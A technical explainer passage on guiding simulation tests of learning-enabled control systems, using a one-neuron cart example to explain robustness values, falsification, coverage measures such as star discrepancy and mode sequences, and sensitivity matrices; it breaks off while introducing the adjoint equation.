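# Using sensitivity analysis and controllability to guide simulation tests of control systems with learned components

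## Control systems with learned parts, and why random simulation misses rare behaviour

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it in the state its designers want. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, and an autopilot keeps an aircraft on course. In many newer systems, a neural network trained on data does part of the work that engineers used to program by hand. A learning-enabled system is a physical system whose software contains at least one such trained part.

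Engineers test such systems largely in simulation because physical testing is often impractical. In *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Aliashrafi Jodat (2026) points out that physically testing an autopilot in every possible scenario would mean crashing thousands of aircraft. But simulations also take time, and there are far more possible runs than anyone could complete. Two areas of mathematics from control engineering help testers choose which ones to run. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a run would change if its starting point or inputs changed slightly. Controllability theory deals with which states an input can bring about.

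### The closed loop

The physical process under control is the plant. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that, together with whatever acts on the plant from now on, determines its future; for a car the list might hold position, heading and speed. Sensors measure the state, the controller g turns the measurement into a command u = g(x), and the command moves the plant into a new state, which the sensors measure again. Wind, a slope in the road or a sensor error also acts on the loop, and the controller does not choose it. This is the disturbance, w, which the tester may vary within stated limits. With x' for the rate of change of x, the whole loop is

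x' = f(x, g(x), w)

where f is the physics and g the learned part. If w includes sensor error, it enters g as well. A network with internal memory needs one more adjustment: Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, add the memory variables to x, after which plant and network form a single system, x' = F(x, w). A trajectory is the sequence of states that this system passes through in one simulation. The initial state and the disturbance over time determine it, provided that the simulator is deterministic. (Some are not, and the same test then passes on one occasion and fails on another.)

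A wrong output from a network does not necessarily make the control system fail. A vision network that misreads one camera frame does no harm if it reads the next one correctly while there is still time to brake. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, describe a good deal of work that tests networks by themselves. This is simpler than testing the whole system, and it can find many errors because networks can respond wrongly to slight changes in their inputs, but it does not show whether those errors make the system fail. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, therefore asked whether errors in a learned component can make the entire system fail, and took automatic emergency braking as their test case. For the same reason, engineers usually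 set requirements on the states of the plant and not on the outputs of the network.

### A cart with one neuron

A small example makes these terms concrete. A cart runs on a straight track, with position p and velocity v, so that x = (p, v). Its controller is a single artificial neuron whose job is to bring the cart to rest at the origin:

p' = v
v' = u + w, with u = −tanh(p + 2v) and |w| ≤ 0.5

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and flattens out at 1 or −1 when x is large. So the neuron's output is roughly proportional to the error near the origin, and its magnitude never exceeds 1.

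If the cart starts at rest at the origin, the command is zero and the disturbance can push the cart either way, though the controller resists as soon as it moves. If the cart starts at rest at p = 20, the controller saturates, because tanh(20) differs from 1 by less than one part in 10¹⁶. It pushes towards the origin at full strength and would push no harder from p = 21. The total acceleration lies between −1.5 and −0.5 whatever the disturbance does, so the cart must move left. After three seconds it is between 13.25 and 17.75.

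The two starts also differ in whether a small initial error shrinks. With no disturbance, runs started at 0 and 0.1 are about 0.02 apart after three seconds. Runs started at 20 and 20.1 are still 0.1 apart, because the controller issues the same command in both.

The Jacobian puts numbers on this. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs, and here the function is F. Replacing the system near one state, or along one trajectory, by the linear system that the Jacobian gives is linearisation. For small changes δp, δv and δw the linearised cart is

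δp' = δv
δv' = −s(δp + 2δv) + δw, with s = 1 − tanh²(p + 2v)

The number s is the slope of the neuron's response. At the origin, s = 1 and the controller corrects every small deviation. When the cart is at rest at p = 20, s is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is effectively zero, so the linearised cart drifts as if it had no controller.

### Requirements and robustness values

A requirement is a condition that every trajectory should meet. Testers usually write it in a formal language such as signal temporal logic, which can express conditions like "always during the first 20 seconds" or "at some point within 100 seconds". It is then easy to compute whether a trajectory passes or fails, but a pass alone can't guide a search for violations. Testers therefore use a robustness value, which measures how far a trajectory is from violating the requirement. It is positive when the trajectory meets the requirement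 and negative when it does not.

If the requirement is that p stay at or below 1 for the first ten seconds, the robustness value is 1 minus the largest value of p in that time. Suppose the cart starts at rest at the origin and the disturbance is a constant 0.5. The controller can balance this push only where tanh(p) = 0.5, at p = 0.549. A numerical solution shows the cart drifting very slightly past that point, to about 0.55, after about seven seconds, so the robustness value is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. With a limit of 0.5, the same trajectory would have a robustness value of −0.05 and would violate the requirement.

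Falsification is the search for an initial state or an input whose trajectory violates a stated requirement. In practice, this mostly means driving the robustness value below zero. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a standard benchmark, a car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers describe the throttle over time and three describe the brake. With full throttle for the first three of the seven settings and none afterwards, the car reaches a top speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds, and the robustness value is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the value is about −0.2, so this input is a counterexample.

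### What the tester has access to

With black-box access, the tester can only supply inputs and observe outputs. White-box access includes the full equations and the network's weights. Grey-box access falls between the two, and in this field has come to mean outputs plus linearisations. Yaghoubi and Fainekos need only the linearised system at points along a trajectory, not the equations of the plant or the architecture of the network. Common modelling tools such as Simulink can extract these linearisations.

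The distinction between black-box and white-box access is not sharp. A tester with a black-box simulator can estimate the Jacobian by changing each input slightly and running the simulation again, though this takes extra simulations and loses some accuracy. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that white-box access may be of little use in practice. Analysts can prove properties of a small network from its weights, but they generally have to treat a network with millions of weights as a black box because it is too large for such proofs.

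### Unforeseen violations and unspecified behaviour

"Unexpected behaviour" refers to two things that need different remedies. In an unforeseen violation, some input breaks an existing requirement, but nobody knows which input. Unspecified behaviour is behaviour for which nobody wrote a requirement.

Falsification searches for unforeseen violations, and its tools keep improving. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to propose inputs and, on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, found counterexamples with fewer simulations on average than existing tools. The robustness value makes such progress possible because the search can use it to check whether each guess is better than the last. But seeking the lowest value also narrows the search. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification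 for tending to settle on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave other possible failures unexplored.

Unspecified behaviour has no score to lower. In the usual testing workflow, an input generator proposes a test, a simulator runs it, and an oracle (a program or a person) decides whether it passes. Aliashrafi Jodat describes the oracle as using requirements drawn from expert knowledge, documentation and standards. If none of these covers a behaviour, the run passes. Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of the specification, so unspecified behaviour does not count as one, though they also warn that in systems with learned components "subtle and emergent failures can go undetected".

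The near miss in the transmission benchmark is a mild case, because the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20-second window closes and the run still passes. The cart is a clearer case. Released at rest from p = 20 with no disturbance, it gains so much speed while the controller is saturated that it overshoots the origin to about p = −2 before turning back. This run would meet a requirement that the cart come within 0.1 of the origin in 30 seconds, even if the cart then hit a wall at p = −1.

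So a tester who worries about unspecified behaviour has to look for runs that differ from those already seen and have a person examine them. This requires a measure of coverage, meaning how much of a chosen space the simulations have explored.

### How many runs it takes

An exhaustive grid search would need 10¹⁰ simulations if each of the ten throttle and brake values had ten possible levels. At one second per simulation, that would take about 317 years on one machine, or four months on a thousand, for a single fixed initial state and a fairly coarse grid. Many simulators take much longer than a second per run because they solve the equations of motion in fine time steps while also imitating the control software.

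Random sampling avoids the grid. How well it works depends on the probability q that one random run shows the behaviour of interest. One run misses it with probability 1 − q, and N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, (1 − q)^N must be at most 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q). With q = 1/10,000, this is −2.9957 / −0.000100005, and the tester needs 29,956 runs. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so N is approximately 3/q. Running only 10,000 simulations gives a 63% chance. At a minute per simulation, 30,000 runs take a tolerable three weeks on one machine, but a behaviour with a probability of one in ten million would need 57 years.

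By the same formula, if 30,000 random runs show no failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1 in 10,000. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road tests of autonomous vehicles. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate for 2013. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

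Estimating how often a failure happens also takes many more runs than seeing it once. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call direct Monte Carlo estimation, in which the tester samples disturbances at random and counts the failures, both inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. For example, at q = 1/10,000, 30,000 runs produce three failures on average, and the standard error of the estimated probability is 58% of its value. Reducing that to 10% takes a million runs.

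q depends on how the tester draws the disturbance as well as on the system. Suppose the tester draws a new w for the cart every tenth of a second, uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The pushes largely cancel, and a cart that starts at the origin stays near it, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The steady push that carried the cart to 0.55 is allowed, but random draws will almost never produce anything like it. The chance that w stays above 0.4 for just the first three seconds is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, which is too small for any realistic number of simulations to overcome. Describing the disturbance by a few numbers, as in the transmission benchmark, makes long pushes common but excludes rapid alternations, which a rare behaviour might depend on.

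Random sampling does not use finished runs to predict nearby ones. After a run from p = 20, a second run from 20.1 under the same disturbance adds almost no new information for the first few seconds, and a tester can predict this from the Jacobian. It is also pointless to search for a disturbance that leaves the cart at p = 19 after three seconds, because the limits on w keep it between 13.25 and 17.75 at that time. A tester who can run only a limited number of simulations therefore needs to consider, before each one, which changes to the start or the disturbance would affect the run and which states the system can reach.

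## Choosing a measure of coverage and of new behaviour

Before choosing the next simulation, a tester has to decide what makes one run different from another. Software engineers usually rely on code coverage, the share of a program that a set of tests has executed. Statement coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each if-then-else. *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems* (Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, 2015) describes a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, as the prevalent practice for control systems. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

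### Why code coverage is a poor guide here

The cart's controller is a single line of code, u = −tanh(p + 2v), with no branches, so one simulation from any starting point gives 100% statement and branch coverage. The controller corrects small errors near the origin and is saturated at p = 20, but code coverage is the same in both cases. The same problem arises with a larger network, which performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are data and not code. The American standards institute NIST (2021) warns that structural coverage, the general name for such measures, may not apply where neural networks or other black-box components do the processing.

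Code coverage is no better suited to the plant. Dang and Nahhal (2009), in *Coverage-guided test generation for continuous and hybrid systems*, point out that a few differential equations can describe a physical system completely but reveal much less about its behaviour than code usually reveals about a program's. They suggest judging a set of tests by whether its trajectories densely cover the states the system can reach, without large gaps.

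Branch coverage is still worth measuring for the conventional software around a network, such as the logic that decides when to apply the emergency brake. For the rest of the loop, the tester needs a measure that depends on what the system did.

### Star discrepancy

Star discrepancy comes from statistics and measures how unevenly a set of points fills a box. Dang and Nahhal (2006), in *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems For Circuit Validation*, turned it into a measure of simulation coverage. The tester chooses a box B in the state space and collects the k states in it that the simulations visited. For every smaller box J that shares B's lower corner, the local discrepancy compares J's share of the points with its share of the volume:

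D(J) = | (number of points in J) / k − (volume of J) / (volume of B) |

The star discrepancy D* is the largest value that D(J) takes over all such boxes, and the coverage is 1 − D*.

Suppose B contains cart positions from 0 to 20 and velocities from −2 to 2, and the simulations have visited ten states in it. Six of these states have a position of at most 10 and a velocity of at most 0. The box J with these limits contains 60% of the points but only 25% of B's area, so D(J) = 0.35. The star discrepancy is therefore at least 0.35, and the coverage is at most 0.65.

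The exact value is easy to compute for a single variable. Ten starting positions at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 have a star discrepancy of 0.05 over the range from 0 to 20, which gives a coverage of 95%. The starts are still 2 apart, so this figure is not the share of the range that the tester has explored. Adding ten more starts between 0 and 2 lowers the coverage to about 55%, although the tester now knows more than before. The measure reflects how evenly the points are spread, not how much of the range has been explored. Corso and colleagues write that testing can end once coverage is close to 1, but by this measure ten runs can be enough to get there. They also describe an alternative, dispersion, which depends on the size of the largest unexplored gap and would not change with the ten extra starts.

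Exact computation soon becomes too slow as the number of variables grows. One of the fastest algorithms that Dang and Nahhal cite takes time proportional to k^(1 + d/2) for k points in d dimensions. With 10,000 points, that is on the order of 10⁸ steps in two dimensions and 10²⁴ in ten. Dang and Nahhal therefore divide B into cells and compute an upper and a lower bound from the number of points in the cells. The gap between the bounds depends on the cells. For an even grid with ten divisions along each axis, their formula allows a gap of up to 0.19 in two dimensions (1 − 0.9²) and 0.65 in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the ten-dimensional grid has 10¹⁰ cells.

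Star discrepancy also ignores the order and timing of the states. If a steady push holds the cart at 0.55, the visited points do not show whether it stayed there for one long period or several short ones, and a requirement may depend on that difference. The measure weights all state variables equally, whether or not they matter for safety.

### A score that rises less for near-repeats

Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, wanted a score that never falls when a test adds a result, stays the same for an exact repeat, and rises less for a similar result than for a dissimilar one. They record events, which in their experiments are crashes. The user chooses a projection, a rule that turns the state at each event into a point z in a space with one or a few dimensions. A bell curve (a normal distribution with standard deviation σ) is then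 centred on each point. The score is the area under the upper outline of all the curves:

score = ∫ max( K(z − z₁), …, K(z − z_m) ) dz

Here K is the bell curve centred at zero, z₁ to z_m are the events, and the user sets the limits of the integral.

In their example, the limits are 0 and 100 and there are two events, at 20 and 60. Each event's curve has an area of 1 and the two hardly overlap, so the score is close to 2.0. A third event at 25 raises the score to 2.595 rather than 3, because its curve overlaps the one at 20. Setting σ = 3 reproduces this score. The two overlapping curves cross at 22.5, halfway between their centres, and 79.8% of each curve's area lies on its own side of the crossing. The area under their joint outline is 2 × 0.798, or about 1.595, and the curve at 60 adds 1.

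The parameter σ determines how different two events must be to count separately. The same three events would score 2.99 with σ = 1 and 2.09 with σ = 10. Sheikhi and colleagues tried several values and found that the scores changed but the ranking of the testing tools did not.

Computing the integral on a grid with 100 points per axis takes 100 evaluations in one dimension, a million in three and 10²⁰ in ten. In practice, the projection therefore has to leave out most of the state, and the score cannot reflect anything left out. If a tester recorded one event per run for the cart and used the position after 60 seconds, runs from p = 20 and p = 0.1 would give almost the same point, because both end near the origin. The overshoot to p = −2 would add nothing to the score. Using the lowest position in each run would capture it, but the tester would have to suspect beforehand that overshoot mattered.

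When the events are crashes, the score also depends on a definition of a crash, so it measures the variety of known kinds of failure. The tester could use the same formula but place the curves at all visited states instead, and the score would then not depend on any definition of failure.

### How a fuzz tester uses the score

Fuzz testing is a technique from software security in which a program makes random changes to valid inputs, known as seeds, and runs the software on the results to see whether it fails. A coverage-guided fuzzer prefers changes that are likely to exercise something new. The fuzzer that Sheikhi and colleagues built, CPSFuzz, works on sequences of inputs over time and repeats the following steps:

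1. It selects the seed that it has used least often from a collection of input sequences that did not cause a crash.
2. It finds the part of the projected space with the lowest score, where it has found few crashes or none.
3. It works out which stretch of the input sequence corresponds to that part of the space, and inserts, removes or replaces random commands only within that stretch.
4. It simulates the new sequence. A crash becomes an event and may raise the score; if there is no crash, the new sequence joins the collection of seeds.

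Leaving the rest of the sequence unchanged helps tests reach the later part of the track. If every command is random, most cars crash early, and a crash ends the useful part of a run. A seed has already brought the car safely past the early corners, so a later change tests how the car behaves beyond them.

Sheikhi and colleagues tried this on a simulator of small autonomous racing cars, where the fuzzer altered the cars' speeds to make them hit each other or the edge of the track. The projection was the percentage of the track completed, with σ = 1. They compared CPSFuzz with purely random inputs and with two existing tools for Python programs. Hypothesis generates inputs that might violate a stated property, and Atheris changes bits and bytes in search of new code coverage. Each tool had five runs of a million frames, or about 2.8 hours of simulated driving. The medians were:

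| Tool | Test cases | Share that crashed | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47.5% | 21.06 |
| Random inputs | 499 | 84.4% | 16.34 |
| Hypothesis | 562 | 89.5% | 13.54 |
| Atheris | 635 | 44.1% | 3.28 |

CPSFuzz produced fewer crashes than random inputs (roughly 170 compared with about 420), but its crashes were spread over most of the track. Random inputs and Hypothesis found few crashes beyond the first 40% of the track, and Atheris found none beyond the first 15%. Atheris is a practical example of code coverage failing to guide a search usefully, though Sheikhi and colleagues attribute much of its poor result to how it alters inputs, since shuffling bytes rarely produces a meaningful driving command.

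CPSFuzz was designed to raise the score used to judge it in the experiment, so some advantage was to be expected. It also ranked first under an older method that groups nearby crashes and counts the groups, with six groups and six isolated crashes. But under that method Hypothesis, with five groups and three isolated crashes, ranked above random inputs, with four groups, while the score reverses that order. The grouping method also has a defect, because additional crashes can merge two groups and lower the count. Still, the disagreement shows that whether one tool explores more than another depends on the measure.

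### Mode sequences

Many control systems switch between discrete modes, as when a transmission changes gear or an autopilot goes from climbing to level flight. A mode sequence is the ordered list of modes a system passes through in one simulation. If two runs have different sequences, a tester can tell that they behaved differently without needing a requirement or a measure of the distance between states.

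Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, use mode sequences to search for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The simulator can be a black box if it is deterministic and outputs the modes. They try to find as many different sequences as possible in a fixed number of runs, for an engineer to examine. They hypothesise that rare sequences are often the most interesting.

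The search saves simulations by predicting which inputs will repeat a mode sequence that has already been seen. An input is a list of n numbers that describe the initial state, the disturbance or both. Wehbe and Bak assume that all inputs with the same mode sequence form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it. If n = 2 and three inputs produce the same sequence, their assumption implies that every input in the triangle formed by those three would produce it too, so the tester can skip the rest of the triangle.

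Their simpler method, convex rejection sampling, draws a random candidate x and checks it against each known region. If the simulated inputs in a region are p₁ to p_m, then x lies inside it when there are weights λ₁ to λ_m, none of them negative, such that

λ₁ + … + λ_m = 1 and λ₁p₁ + … + λ_m p_m = x

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently even when n is large. If x is inside any region, the method discards x and draws another. Otherwise it simulates x. If the simulation produces a new mode sequence, the method starts a new region. If the sequence is familiar, the method enlarges the existing region for that sequence.

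A candidate that passes this check may still lie only just outside a region, where it will probably repeat that region's sequence. Region distance maximisation avoids this by searching for the input farthest from its nearest region. Such an input either produces a new sequence or enlarges a known region considerably. The program can measure distance to the region itself, which requires solving a linear program for every region and trial point. Measuring distance to the nearest simulated input is faster, but the farthest point may then be inside a large region, so the program has to check for this before simulating.

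### What the mode-sequence experiments found

The largest gains were on a synthetic problem with 100 regions, a few large and the rest small, which were all convex and so satisfied the assumption exactly. With five input variables, region distance maximisation found about 70 of the regions in 1,000 runs, while random sampling needed about 354,000 runs to find 69, over 350 times as many. Convex rejection sampling was only twice as fast as random sampling with five variables. With ten, it was slower, taking 1,000 runs to find what random sampling found in 765. This comparison may slightly understate its performance, because it counts all 1,000 runs even if the last discovery came earlier. But the method also did poorly because even a simple box has 1,024 corners in ten dimensions, so enclosing a region takes a great many runs, and hardly any candidates fell inside one.

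The remaining benchmarks are models of physical systems. In the navigation benchmarks, an object moves across a grid in which each cell pushes it towards a particular velocity, and the mode sequence is the list of cells it visits. On the NAV 10 benchmark, region distance maximisation found an average of over 136 sequences in 5,000 runs, while 100,000 random runs found fewer than half as many. Over all 16 navigation cases, the average gain was 2.63 times for convex rejection sampling and 6.24 times for region distance maximisation.

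The second average depends heavily on NAV 10, where the gain was 36-fold. The median over the 16 cases is about 3.6 and the lowest value is 1.4. Wehbe and Bak also left out navigation cases with ten or fewer sequences, because random sampling finds that few quickly enough. The gain on a new system is therefore likely to be a few-fold, and there may be none if the system has few distinct behaviours or if they are all about equally common.

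The gearbox benchmark models a sleeve that has to slide into a gear and bounces off the teeth until the two line up. The mode sequence lists the bounces. Region distance maximisation took 515.8 runs on average to find 30 sequences, compared with 4,358.4 for random sampling.

For an automatic transmission with ten throttle and brake values, Wehbe and Bak defined a behaviour as a combination of pass/fail results on 13 requirements, instead of using the order of the gears. Region distance maximisation took 231.9 runs to find 17 combinations, and random sampling took 530.7. This shows that the method can work on a system without convenient modes. However, the measure again depends on requirements, so two runs count as the same if they differ only in ways that none of the 13 requirements covers.

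None of these benchmarks contains a learned component. The method needs only inputs and mode sequences, so it would run unchanged on a system that has one. But a neural-network controller often has no obvious modes, and the tester would have to define some. In many networks each neuron is either active or inactive at any moment, so the tester could treat each pattern of active neurons as a mode. With thousands of neurons, though, almost every run would have a different mode sequence, and the sequences would not help the tester choose which runs to examine.

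Even sensible modes can produce more sequences than is practical to review. On the benchmark NAV 24, the search found about 900 sequences in 5,000 runs. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take an engineer 75 hours.

### When the convexity assumption fails

The assumption fails even for the cart. Suppose the tester varies only the cart's starting position, between −20 and 20, with the cart at rest and no disturbance. The controller has two modes, saturated when its command exceeds 0.9 in magnitude and unsaturated otherwise. Because the cart's equations are symmetrical, a run from −20 mirrors a run from 20 and has the same mode sequence. If the tester simulates these two starts first, the assumption implies that every start between them also has that sequence. The region then covers the whole range, so convex rejection sampling simulates no more starts.

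But if the cart starts within 1.47 of the origin, the controller never saturates. These starts make up 7.4% of the range, so random sampling would need about 14 runs on average to find one, while the accelerated search would never find one.

Treating saturation to the left and saturation to the right as separate modes helps in this case, because runs from opposite sides then have different sequences. In a larger system the tester might not notice the problem. Any small region of inputs where the system behaves differently goes unsimulated once the inputs around it have produced the same sequence, and the results don't show that anything is missing. Such regions are a greater concern with learned components because, as Tran and Xiang note, networks can respond wrongly to slight changes in their inputs.

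Wehbe and Bak acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold strictly in real systems, and they suggest occasionally sampling inside known regions. If one run in ten is an unrestricted random draw, the tester will still find a hidden pocket eventually, but will need about ten times as many runs as with random sampling alone. This seems reasonable when the search finds everything else several times faster.

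### The denominator of a coverage percentage

A count of mode sequences can't be converted to a percentage, because nobody knows how many sequences there are in total. Star discrepancy gives a percentage relative to a box that the tester chose, but the system may be unable to reach most of that box. For example, *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) uses star discrepancy to report about 52% coverage for simulations of a chemical plant, relative to a hypothetical full grid over the chosen operating ranges.

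The choice of box can greatly change the coverage score. Take the cart that starts at rest at p = 20 and can only be between 13.25 and 17.75 after three seconds, and suppose the tester measures coverage of its position at that moment over the range from 0 to 20. The interval from 0 up to 13.25 is 66% of the range and can never contain a point, so the star discrepancy is at least 0.66 and the coverage can't exceed 34%, however many runs the tester does. If the tester used the range from 13.25 to 17.75 instead, enough well-chosen runs could score close to 100%.

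Coverage should therefore be measured as a percentage of the reachable set, which contains all the states that the system can enter from the allowed initial states under the allowed inputs. If the tester uses a larger box, the percentage is too low, and a search that tries to raise it will aim at states that no input can produce. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017) warn in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* that such a search can take a long time in systems with low controllability, where some regions of the state space are difficult or impossible to reach. If the box is too small, it leaves out reachable states and the percentage is too high.

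Finding the exact reachable set is as hard as answering the safety question itself. A tester who had the set could check it for unsafe states and would not need to measure coverage. In practice, the tester has to estimate the set and should report the estimate with the coverage percentage.

Adimoolam and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring coverage of the inputs, all of which the tester can simulate by definition. They divide the input space into l equal cells, count the number N of cells that contain at least one simulated input, and define cell occupancy as

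log N / log l

Cell occupancy never falls when the tester adds a run. Its logarithms keep the value in a convenient range when l, the number of cells, is huge, but they also make the value easy to misread. With ten input values and ten divisions for each, l is 10¹⁰. If 30,000 runs all fall in different cells, cell occupancy is 0.45, although the runs have reached only three cells in every million.

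Covering the inputs also doesn't guarantee covering the behaviour, because rapid disturbances to the cart largely cancel out. Runs spread evenly over the inputs can therefore be spread very unevenly over the states.

### Why full coverage is not safety

Even complete coverage of the right set would not prove a system safe, because a coverage measure uses a finite number of simulated points or cells, and a failure can lie between them. Adimoolam and colleagues prove that a search which keeps filling new cells will eventually find a violation, but only under three conditions. The system and its requirement must be continuous, so that small changes in the input cause small changes in the robustness value. All inputs near the violating input must also violate the requirement, and the cells must be small enough.

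How small the cells must be depends on the width of the violating region, which the tester doesn't know. Suppose there are ten input values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and every input within a distance of 0.05 from a particular input violates the requirement. To be certain that at least one cell lies entirely within this region, the tester needs cells with sides of at most 0.05/√10, or about 0.016, which means about 10¹⁸ cells. With larger cells, the tester could simulate an input in every cell and still miss the violation.

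Coverage also does not depend on whether the runs were acceptable. Once one simulation includes the cart's overshoot to p = −2, the states it passes through count as covered, even if nobody has checked whether there is a wall at p = −1.

Coverage can still help a search for failures. A search that only lowers the robustness value can get stuck near an input that has a lower value than its neighbours but does not violate the requirement. Favouring unexplored inputs moves the search elsewhere. Adimoolam and colleagues alternated between lowering robustness and exploring new inputs on a difficult requirement from an engine-control benchmark. The combined search found a violation from every random starting point they tried, whereas neither random sampling nor the optimiser alone did so.

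## Computing sensitivities while the simulation runs

A tester can apply a coverage measure to a run only after simulating it, but can use sensitivity analysis to predict from one finished run how nearby runs would turn out. The sensitivity matrix S(t) is the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the initial state. If two runs meet the same disturbance and their initial states differ by a small vector δ, their states at time t differ by approximately S(t)δ. With n state variables, S(t) is an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in variable i at time t per unit change in the initial value of variable j.

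### The sensitivity equation

There is rarely a formula for the trajectory that a tester could differentiate, but the differential equation for the state leads to one for S. The state obeys x' = F(x, w), where F(x, w) = f(x, g(x), w). Differentiating both sides with respect to the initial state gives the rate of change of S on the left. On the right, the chain rule gives the Jacobian of F times S. So

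S' = A(t) S, with S(0) = I

Here A(t) is the Jacobian of F with respect to x at the state the run has reached by time t. I is the identity matrix, because at time zero a change in the start is the whole change. The command u = g(x) also depends on the state, so A has two parts:

A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂x)

The first part is the plant's response with the command held fixed. The second part contains the network's Jacobian, ∂g/∂x, because a change in the state alters the network's output, and the altered command then acts on the plant. For an ordinary layered network, ∂g/∂x is the product of the weight matrices and the activation slopes of the neurons between them.

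If the network steers from camera images, g includes the camera, and ∂g/∂x requires the derivative of every pixel with respect to the state. Ordinary rendering software doesn't supply these derivatives. Differentiable renderers do, but *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a separate field with its own difficulties, which arise where one object starts to hide another.

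A similar equation gives the effect of a disturbance that stays constant during the run. If S_w is the derivative of the state with respect to w, then

S_w' = A S_w + B, with S_w(0) = 0

where B = ∂F/∂w is the direct effect of the disturbance on the rate of change. S_w starts at zero because the disturbance has not yet had time to act. If w includes sensor error, B contains a term (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂w), since the error reaches the plant through the network. The same equation works for a fixed parameter such as a vehicle's mass.

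### The cart's sensitivity matrices

For the cart, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, A = (0, 1; −s, −2s) and B = (0; 1). If the cart rests at the origin with no disturbance, s stays at 1, and the solution is S(t) = e^(−t) (1 + t, t; −t, 1 − t). After three seconds,

S(3) = e⁻³ (4, 3; −3, −2) ≈ (0.199, 0.149; −0.149, −0.100)

The first entry, 0.199, agrees with the earlier simulation, in which a gap of 0.1 shrank to about 0.02.

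A cart released at rest from p = 20 is at p = 15.5 after three seconds, moving left at a speed of 3. Even then s is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the controller has been saturated throughout and

S(3) ≈ (1, 3; 0, 1)

As before, a difference in the starting position stays the same, but a difference of 0.1 in the starting velocity becomes a difference of 0.3 in position.

The disturbance also has a much larger effect on the saturated cart. S_w(3) is about (0.80; 0.15) from the origin and (4.5; 3) from p = 20. Since w can be at most 0.5 in either direction, the predicted final position from p = 20 is 15.5 ± 2.25, which is the range from 13.25 to 17.75 found earlier.

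### What the singular values mean

The starts at a distance of 0.1 from the original one form a circle around it, and multiplying by S turns the circle into an ellipse. The singular values of S are the factors by which the circle's radius stretches or shrinks along the axes of the ellipse.

At the origin the singular values are 0.31 and 0.008. By the linear estimate, every run that starts on the circle is within 0.031 of the original run after three seconds. From p = 20 the singular values are 3.3 and 0.30, so by the same estimate some neighbouring runs end 0.33 away.

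The direction for the singular value 3.3 is (0.29, 0.96), which is mostly a change in velocity. A tester who wants a different outcome from p = 20 should therefore change the starting velocity before the starting position. The direction for 0.30 is (0.96, −0.29), which corresponds to a cart that starts further to the right but moves to the left and makes up most of the distance within three seconds.

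Singular values depend on the time at which they are computed. At the origin, the largest is 0.89 after one second, so two runs that end close together may have differed noticeably earlier. Singular values also depend on units. Measuring position in units a hundred times smaller, without changing the units of velocity, changes the 3 in the matrix for p = 20 to 300 and raises the largest singular value to about 300. The tester should first scale the variables so that a change of 1 matters about equally in each.

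### Disturbances that change during the run

Testers often describe a changing disturbance as a series of steps, with a constant value w_k during step k. Changing w_k affects the state at the end of that step directly, and affects later states only through it. Let A_k be the derivative of the state at the end of step k with respect to the state at its beginning, and B_k the derivative with respect to w_k. The derivative of the state after N steps with respect to w_k is then

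A_(N−1) A_(N−2) … A_(k+1) B_k

Shu and colleagues give this formula and point out that the order of the factors matters. *Sensitive State-Space Exploration*, by Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2008), instead prints a product of the input sensitivities of successive steps. This product is not defined in general. For the cart, it would mean multiplying two 2×1 matrices. The factors for the later steps have to be state sensitivities.

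With three steps of one second each, the formula gives these changes in the cart's position after three seconds, per unit of disturbance:

| Disturbance acts during | Starting at the origin | Starting at p = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First second | 0.21 | 2.5 |
| Second second | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Third second | 0.26 | 0.5 |

An early push affects the saturated cart most, because the extra velocity has more time to change its position. Near the origin, the controller has time to undo much of an early push, so a push midway through the run has more effect.

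### The adjoint equation

A tester often needs the derivatives of a single number, such as the final position, with respect to a great many inputs. The adjoint equation provides them in one backward pass. Let λ(T) be the gradient of that number with respect to the final state, and solve

λ' = −Aᵀ λ

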